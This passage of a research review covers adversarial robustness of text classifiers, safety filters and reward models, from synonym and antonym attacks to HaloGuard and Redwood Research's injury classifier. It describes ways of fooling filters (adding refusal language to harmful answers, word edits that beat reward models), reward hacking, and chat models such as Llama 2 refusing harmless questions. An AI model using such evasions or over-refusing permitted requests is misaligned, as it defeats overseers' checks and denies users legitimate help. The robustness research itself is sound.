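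With BERT on IMDb reviews, SAFER gave a correct and guaranteed label for 87.35% of texts. Ordinary BERT fell from 91% to 20.1% accuracy when Ye and colleagues attacked it with TextFooler. However, SAFER's guarantee depends on the quality of its synonym table. If the table lists "competition" as a synonym for "race", the guarantee also covers changing "the whole race of human kind" to "the whole competition of human kind".

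To test for missed changes, Chen and colleagues replaced one word with its antonym. The attack succeeds if the classifier's prediction stays the same. The idea goes back to *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018), in which Niu and Bansal changed sentences such as "You need to install Ubuntu" to "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" and checked whether a technical-support chatbot's response changed.

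Chen and colleagues used MNLI without the pairs labelled neutral, and QQP, where the classifier's task is to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. "Fooling edits" refers to Yoo and Qi's training loop.

| Task and model | Attack | Ordinary training | Fooling edits | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | Synonym | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
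| MNLI, BERT | Antonym | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Synonym | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Antonym | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| QQP, BERT | Synonym | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% |
| QQP, BERT | Antonym | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | Synonym | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | Antonym | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% |

SAFER made antonym attacks more successful in all four cases, and also on two smaller tests with BERT. As with the digits, the problem barely showed in ordinary accuracy, which fell only from 84.0% to 83.8% for BERT on MNLI. Training in smaller batches made synonym attacks succeed even less often and antonym attacks even more often.

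But SAFER replaces words at random without checking whether the prediction changes, so it doesn't train on fooling edits. Yoo and Qi's loop does, and it had almost no effect on the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI. On QQP, that rate rose by two points for RoBERTa and fell by nearly nine for BERT. Chen and colleagues report no spread for these figures, which suggests they come from single runs. Their evidence for a trade-off comes from heavy training on random synonyms, and the results for fooling edits don't show one. The loop also gave less protection against synonym attacks than SAFER did, so the harm may appear only when a classifier becomes very resistant to them.

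### What the antonym test can miss

The test assumes that replacing a word with its antonym changes the true label, but Chen and colleagues give a counterexample. In the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the premise implies that "we should have some outdoor activities". Keeping the same answer here is correct, but the test counts it as a failure. Some of the rise under SAFER could therefore come from classifiers getting better at ignoring an irrelevant word. Chen and colleagues say that antonyms usually changed the meaning, but they don't report how often people thought the label had changed.

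They used only sentence pairs because an opposite word is likely to break the relation between two sentences. In a trial on comments labelled for toxicity, adding toxic words worked almost every time, which left no trade-off to measure. The type of edit also matters, since adding or removing negation instead of swapping antonyms again produced a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

MNLI has a further weakness as a test of missed changes, because classifiers can often guess its labels from cues that remain after important words are removed. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from MNLI pairs in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, which means it still labelled about 73% of pairs correctly. On Adversarial NLI, which crowdworkers wrote to fool strong models, a larger RoBERTa kept only 24% of its above-chance accuracy.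 A classifier that labels pairs using only the wording of the hypothesis won't respond to an antonym in the premise, however it was trained. This may help explain why ordinary classifiers missed more than half of the antonym edits on MNLI, but it doesn't explain why SAFER made them miss more.

### Balanced Adversarial Training

Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT), which uses both kinds of edit. For each text $x$, it makes a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$, again without checking the classifier's predictions. It then adds a term to the ordinary loss that pulls $x_s$ towards $x$ in the classifier's internal representation and pushes $x_a$ away. They tried two forms of this term:

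$$L_{\text{pair}} = \alpha\, d(x, x_s) + \beta \max\big(0,\; m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

The distance $d$ is based on cosine similarity and runs from 0 to 1. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $m$ is a margin. The pairwise loss treats the two distances separately. The triplet loss compares them and falls to zero once the antonym version is farther away than the synonym version by at least $m$.

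Suppose the synonym version lies at a distance of 0.10 from the original and the antonym version at 0.15. With $m = 1$, the value that worked best, the triplet loss is $0.10 + 1 - 0.15 = 0.95$. If training moves the two versions to 0.05 and 0.80, the loss falls to 0.25. It reaches zero only when the synonym version coincides with the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible. Since no distance exceeds 1, neither maximum takes effect at this margin, and the two losses differ only in their weights.

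For BERT on MNLI, the triplet version of BAT cut the success rate of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3% and that of synonym attacks from 36.6% to 25.7%, with slightly higher ordinary accuracy. SAFER cut synonym success to 10.6%, so BAT achieved less than half of SAFER's reduction. With RoBERTa, BAT achieved less than a fifth of it. Synonym success was 27.5%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training and 10.0% after SAFER, while antonym success fell to 33.0%.

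Neither loss requires a label for the antonym version, so both can be used when nobody has checked what the label should be. But BAT also pushes the two texts apart when the antonym doesn't change the label, as in the weather example. The training and test antonyms both came from WordNet, a dictionary database, so a classifier could score well by reacting to any antonym, relevant or not. A test on label-changing edits written by people would have exposed such a classifier.

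Other researchers have also reduced missed changes by training on them directly. Niu and Bansal penalised their chatbot for giving a negated message the same response as the original. This made it more sensitive to negation without worsening its responses to ordinary messages, though they didn't check whether the chatbot also became easier to fool. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) describes an attack that reverses a text's meaning while keeping most of its content and leaving the model's prediction unchanged. The edits fooled sentiment and inference models and transferred to commercial services from Microsoft and Google. Adversarial training on these edits partly protected the models.

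### Edits written by people

*CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) avoided the problem with antonyms by using contrast sets, in which people chose the new labels. It compared ordinary training with FreeLB, the embedding-space method. FreeLB uses no edited texts, but it searches for damaging changes, so it is closer to training on fooling edits than SAFER is.

| Model and training | IMDb, TextFooler edits | IMDb, label-changing edits | SNLI, TextFooler edits | SNLI, label-changing edits |
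|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 88.7% | 89.8% | 48.6% | 73.0% |
| BERT, FreeLB | 91.9% | 87.7% | 56.1% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 93.9% | 93.0% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| RoBERTa, FreeLB | 95.2% | 92.6% | 58.1% | 74.6% |

Accuracy on label-changing edits fell slightly in all four comparisons, consistent with the trade-off. If the IMDb test contained 488 revised reviews, as Kaushik and colleagues' did, the drop is about ten reviews for BERT and about two for RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues appear to have chosen each ordinary model's learning rate by its score on the label-changing edits. They don't say whether they did the same for FreeLB, and if they didn't, this could explain part of the difference.

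One review that BERT misclassified only after FreeLB training suggests how the harm might arise. The reviewer writes warmly about the Muppets but says this film causes dizziness and isn't for knowledgeable adults. Ordinary BERT labelled the review negative, but BERT trained with FreeLB labelled it positive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the FreeLB-trained model treated the few negative phrases as noise.

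The CLINE method continues RoBERTa's general training before the model learns any particular task. It makes two versions of each sentence, one by replacing words with synonyms and related words, and the other by replacing words with antonyms and random words. RoBERTa then learns to spot the replaced words and to place the synonym version closer to the original than the antonym version. Consistency rose by 1.4 to 7.2 points on all four contrast sets tested, and accuracy on TextFooler edits rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points on all four adversarial sets. The gains against fooling edits are tiny, but a classifier can evidently improve on fooling edits and label-changing edits at once.

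### Missed changes in large language models

Large language models also miss changes that should alter their answers. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models from early 2025 50 programming problems in which they had changed single words to reverse the task, such as "max" to "min". A program written for the new task should fail the original problem's tests, but only 54% of the models' programs did. That figure may overstate how often the models followed the change, since a broken program would also fail. Replacing a descriptive function name with a neutral one raised the share to 66%, so the models had partly been relying on the name. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) found a similar weakness on slightly altered school-level problems. Showing models examples of altered problems helped, but their scores remained more than 30% below those on the originals.

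The problem persists in newer models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated between 37% and 71% of their originally correct answers after the negation. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%.

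None of these studies compares a model before and after robustness training, so they can't show that such training causes the failures. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest another cause. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, apparently because the effect of "not" was too weak to outweigh a strong preference. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained models to shift their preferences further when they had been more confident in the original answer. This reduced the failures and harmed the models' general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

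## Safety filters and reward models

A safety filter is a classifier that labels a request to a language model, or the model's answer, as harmful or harmless. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model to give better ones. Errors in either matter more than errors in classifying film reviews, partly because people who want harmful answers keep trying to get past the filter, and a language model in training tends to give more of the answers that the reward model overrates.

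### Why filters block harmless questions

Words such as "kill" and "bomb" occur mostly in the harmful part of a filter's training data. If 90 of every 100 training texts containing "kill" are harmful, a filter that flags every text with that word is correct on 90% of them. But most real users' questions containing the word may be about computer processes, weeds or video games. If only one in 100 of these questions is harmful, the same filter is wrong on 99% of them.

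The remedy is to put the word in texts with both labels, which also worked for "horror" in film reviews. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to test models. It contains 250 safe questions that include alarming words or touch on sensitive topics, and 200 unsafe questions made by minimally editing the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Some unsafe questions serve as the contrast for two safe ones. A model can't pass the test by refusing every question or by answering every question.

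Röttger and colleagues tested chat models, which can refuse a request without a separate filter, on 250 safe questions. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. It at least partly refused all 25 questions that set a violent or illegal act in a safe context such as a video game. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250, and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words.

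Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) showed XSTest questions to several filters, adding a tenth of the text at a time. The scores often jumped towards "unsafe" as soon as a short, telling fragment appeared, before the filters had seen the rest of the question, which might have explained it.

Some current filters do well on the full questions. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a filter that flagged 4% of the safe questions and had an F1 score of 95.26%. F1 averages the share of flagged texts that are harmful and the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. These figures mean that, on the full test, the filter flagged 10 safe questions and missed 9 unsafe ones. It therefore got both questions right in at least 222 of the 250 pairs.

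*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) treats a high XSTest score as a sign that a filter interprets words in context. That is reasonable, but the test has only 450 short questions and has been public since 2023. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a filter relies on keywords than a high score is that it doesn't.

### How HaloGuard builds its pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to training. It describes two openly available request filters from Astroware AI, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The developers first wrote 46 policies, divided into 2,940 narrow topics. The policies on harmful subjects list what to block and which similar requests to allow. The entry on arson, for instance, notes that "accelerant" is also a normal word in fire investigation.

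A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless twin together. The twin keeps the topic and as much of the sensitive vocabulary as possible, but has a legitimate purpose. It approaches the topic from one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensic work. The model imitates the length and tone of real prompts to keep the phrasing realistic.

The source pool contains 155,769 of these harmless twins. If each had its own harmful partner, at least 311,538 texts would be linked to a partner, but only 231,231 are. Some twins must therefore share a partner or lack a recorded one, so the matching is not strictly "one to one".

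The finished dataset has about 1.26 million texts. Of these, 35% are harmful requests, 48% are harmless requests close to a forbidden topic, and 17% are ordinary requests. The developers include the ordinary ones because a filter trained on too little everyday text can start to flag anything unfamiliar as harmful.

Most of the label checks are automatic. One rejects or rewrites texts that were meant to be harmless but contain usable instructions for causing harm. Another removes refusals that a language model wrote in place of the requested text. A judge model compares each text with its policy and rewrites the text if necessary. Another model has to justify the label, and texts whose labels it can't justify are flagged for review. The developers also keep each pair, with all its variants and translations, in the same data split, so that the filter is never tested on the counterpart of a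 text it was trained on.

Automatic checks have the weakness that *Truth or Twist?* found in judge models. In a trial with Amharic, HaloGuard's checker rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful requests, though other checks and a manual review found the translations accurate. The developers then switched off that check for several African languages.

### What HaloGuard's results say about pairing

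The table gives F1 scores on seven test sets. The last column shows the best score among eight other open filters on each set.

| Test set | HaloGuard, 0.8B | HaloGuard, 4B | Best other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 81.0 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 75.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
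| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.9 |
| Average | 90.9 | 92.1 | 87.0 |

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on both. The smaller HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. For the larger model, *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the corresponding rates as 4.7% and 7.7% in one place and 3.5% and 9.6% in another, so it is unclear which kind of error the extra size reduced.

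The largest gains came on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and HaloGuard's generator had imitated prompts from the training portions of both. Familiar phrasing may have helped, but it probably doesn't fully explain the gains. The WildGuard filter trained directly on data from the same source as WildGuardTest and scored 88.9 there. HaloGuard also drew on Aegis but didn't lead on the Aegis test.

The developers reviewed 1,420 of the filter's errors against their own policies and concluded that the test's label was wrong in 51.5% of them, including 77% of the cases counted as missed harmful requests. One request labeled harmful was for a joke about men. Correcting these labels lowers the smaller model's rate of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the corrections are hard to dispute, but the review covered only errors. A wrong label that matched the filter's output still counts as a success, so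 the corrections could hardly have made the score worse.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the pairs, because HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in base model, data and policies, and its developers report no version trained without the twins. A fair test would replace the twins with an equal number of unpaired harmless requests that use the same sensitive words.

The pairs are also not minimal, because the developers chose realistic harmless requests over small edits. A request for help with arson and a question about how investigators trace an accelerant may share a topic and a few words but little else. The filter could therefore learn, for example, that a scholarly tone means a request is harmless. To prevent this, the developers used the same educational and fictional framings for both harmful and harmless requests. In that respect, the method draws as much on the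 argument for varied data as on the argument for minimal edits.

The closest evidence to a controlled comparison comes from an early version in which the developers mistakenly translated only the harmful texts into other languages. The filter learned to associate non-Latin script with harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless twins as well reduced the problem. This shows how quickly a filter picks up a cue that appears in only one class, though any harmless Chinese text might have helped as much as the twins.

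The problem didn't disappear, either. The next table shows the share of harmless requests that the filters flagged in a multilingual test.

| Language group | Harmful share of training texts | Harmless requests flagged, 0.8B | Harmless requests flagged, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
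| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 52.6% |

Even in English, the smaller filter flagged 22.1% of harmless requests here, compared with 4.3% on the earlier tests. In Indic and Southeast Asian languages it flagged about two thirds, so including translated twins for these languages in the training data was not enough to prevent over-refusal. The developers blame thin coverage, saying these two groups had the smallest share of harmful training texts. But in their own figures, the share was lowest for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the filter did much better.

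### When edited pairs make the problem worse

Training on minimal pairs can also strengthen a classifier's association between a sensitive word and a label. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the training posts for sexism and hate speech classifiers with minimal label-changing edits. They then tested the classifiers on hostile and non-hostile texts that mention women, minorities or other groups. HateCheck is a set of test sentences written to expose particular weaknesses. The figures are for BERT.

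| Task and test | Harmless texts flagged, originals only | Harmless texts flagged, with edits | Harmful texts missed, originals only | Harmful texts missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

In three of the four tests, training on the edits led to more false alarms. It also led to fewer misses, so part of the change may come from the models flagging more text overall. A higher threshold for flagging might remove some of the added false alarms.

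The choice of words to edit seems to matter too. Changing "women can't drive" to "drunk people can't drive" removes the sexism, but it also removes "women" from the harmless version, which makes the word a better predictor of sexism. Edits to words that name a group produced the highest false-alarm rates on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds reduced false alarms on HateCheck without lowering F1.

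The exception in the table supports the same explanation. More than half of the hate-speech edits changed words for emotions, which can leave the name of the group in both versions. BERT trained on these edits stopped flagging sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". HaloGuard's rule that the twin should keep the sensitive vocabulary therefore seems well founded, though nobody has tested the rule separately.

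Filters that check a model's answers can learn a shortcut in the other direction. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled harmless. A filter trained on such data can learn to treat refusal language as a sign that an answer is harmless, even when the rest of the answer is harmful. Adding refusal language to harmful answers misled the WildGuard filter on 37.7% of them, compared with 0.7% for neutral text.

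Two filters trained on data from Aegis 2.0 were misled in only about 5% of cases, close to their rates with neutral text. That dataset includes 5,200 added synthetic safe answers that variously refuse, offer help, explain a danger or change the subject. The greater variety of harmless examples could plausibly explain why these filters were misled less often, but they also differ from the others in other ways. Training data that pairs refusal phrases with harmful content, labelled harmful, would counter the shortcut more directly. Feng and colleagues instead switched off a few components inside seven filters, which cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining.

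### Reward models and small edits that need not fool them

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. It fails when it scores the rejected answer higher. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin study this failure together with similar ones in retrievers, which search a large collection for passages relevant to a query, and rerankers, which put the best of those passages in order.

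Their training makes one small edit to each text, such as a typing error, a word swap or an added irrelevant sentence. If $s(x)$ is the score of the original text and $s(x')$ the score of the edited one, the model pays a penalty of

$$w \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the training. With $w = 1$, an edit that raises a score from 1.0 to 1.5 costs 0.25, and an edit that lowers it costs nothing. The edit doesn't have to fool the model. If the preferred answer scores 4.0, a rejected answer that rises to 1.5 still loses, but the penalty applies anyway.

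This rule also avoids much of the labelling problem. Nobody has to decide whether the edited answer is exactly as good as the original, only that a typing error or a stray sentence hasn't improved it. (A plausible word swap occasionally might.)

To test the reward models, Tamber and colleagues edited each rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one or reached 512 edits. The first three numeric columns give the average number of edits needed, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of inserted sentences that raised the score of a good answer, so lower is better.

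| Edits used in training | Typing errors and shuffled words | Swaps chosen with the gradient | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.33% |
| Typing errors and shuffled words | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.79% |
| Swaps chosen with the gradient | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.04% |
| Small changes to the embeddings | 148 | 123 | 66 | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% |
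| All four combined | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of word-level edit gave good protection against the others. Protection carried over less well between word-level edits and inserted sentences, especially in rerankers. Training a reranker on typing errors slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training it on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2% but made it a little easier to fool with typing errors. Combining the methods gave the best all-round results, which fits the finding that training on a narrow set of edits protects mainly against similar edits. The combination lowered the reward model's ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points and slightly improved both search models.

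The third attack, plausible word swaps, allows a fair comparison of the first two kinds of training, because neither used it. Reward models trained on typing errors withstood 71 swaps, and those trained on gradient-chosen swaps withstood 76. For rerankers the figures were 115 and 111, and for retrievers 39 and 35. Training on gradient-chosen swaps therefore had no consistent advantage over training on typing errors.

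Even with the combined training, which made attacks harder, between 63% and 97% of word-level attacks on the reward model succeeded when 512 edits were allowed. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller edit limit would have made the same models look much safer. Bigger models don't solve the problem by themselves. In a family of three strong reward models, the middle-sized one, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust.

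They also tested whether the training reduces reward hacking, in which a language model learns to earn high scores without giving better answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and, separately, with a robust one, then had another language model compare the answers to 1,774 prompts. In one setting, the judge preferred the answers from robust training 46.3% of the time and those from ordinary training 42.6%; the rest were ties. In a second setting, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The language model also drifted less from its starting point when trained with the robust reward model. These gains are statistically significant but small, and they depend on a single judge, which may have its own weaknesses.

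This bears on Luu and Inoue's hypothesis because it is evidence that small edits can help without fooling the model. It is unclear whether edits that fool the model would have helped more, because Tamber and colleagues didn't compare edits that changed the ranking with equally small edits that didn't.

### Editing stories until an injury filter fails

An earlier project, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), did require every edit to fool the filter. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for failures that must never happen. Contractors rewrote passages until the classifier gave a probability of injury below 5% but a reader could still tell that someone was hurt. In the last round, a tool highlighted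 influential words and suggested replacements.

Separate human labellers decided the true labels. Contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed described an injury, but labellers agreed with them on only 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the training set. (A later post from the team gives 79%.) Automatically labelling every successful edit as "injury" would have put many wrong labels into the training data.

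After the researchers retrained the classifier on all the edits, contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. On ordinary passages, the classifier missed two injuries out of 2,447 both before and after retraining. The researchers kept the training set at 166,210 passages throughout by removing ordinary passages as they added edited ones, so the improvement didn't come from extra data.

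The team soon became less positive about the result. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Redwood Research reported that the retrained classifier still failed to flag a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. A researcher had found the passage in about 40 minutes. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier detecting signs of the contractors' edits. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted edits, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. Continually generating new examples is meant to solve this problem.

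Redwood Research attributed the remaining failures mainly to the contractors writing borderline cases. Their instructions were to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, which led them to write passages that only hinted at one. Training on many such cases did not remove the blatant failures, where a human would clearly see an injury. Those failures matter most for a safety filter, and Redwood Research concluded that it should have paid contractors to find the most egregious ones.
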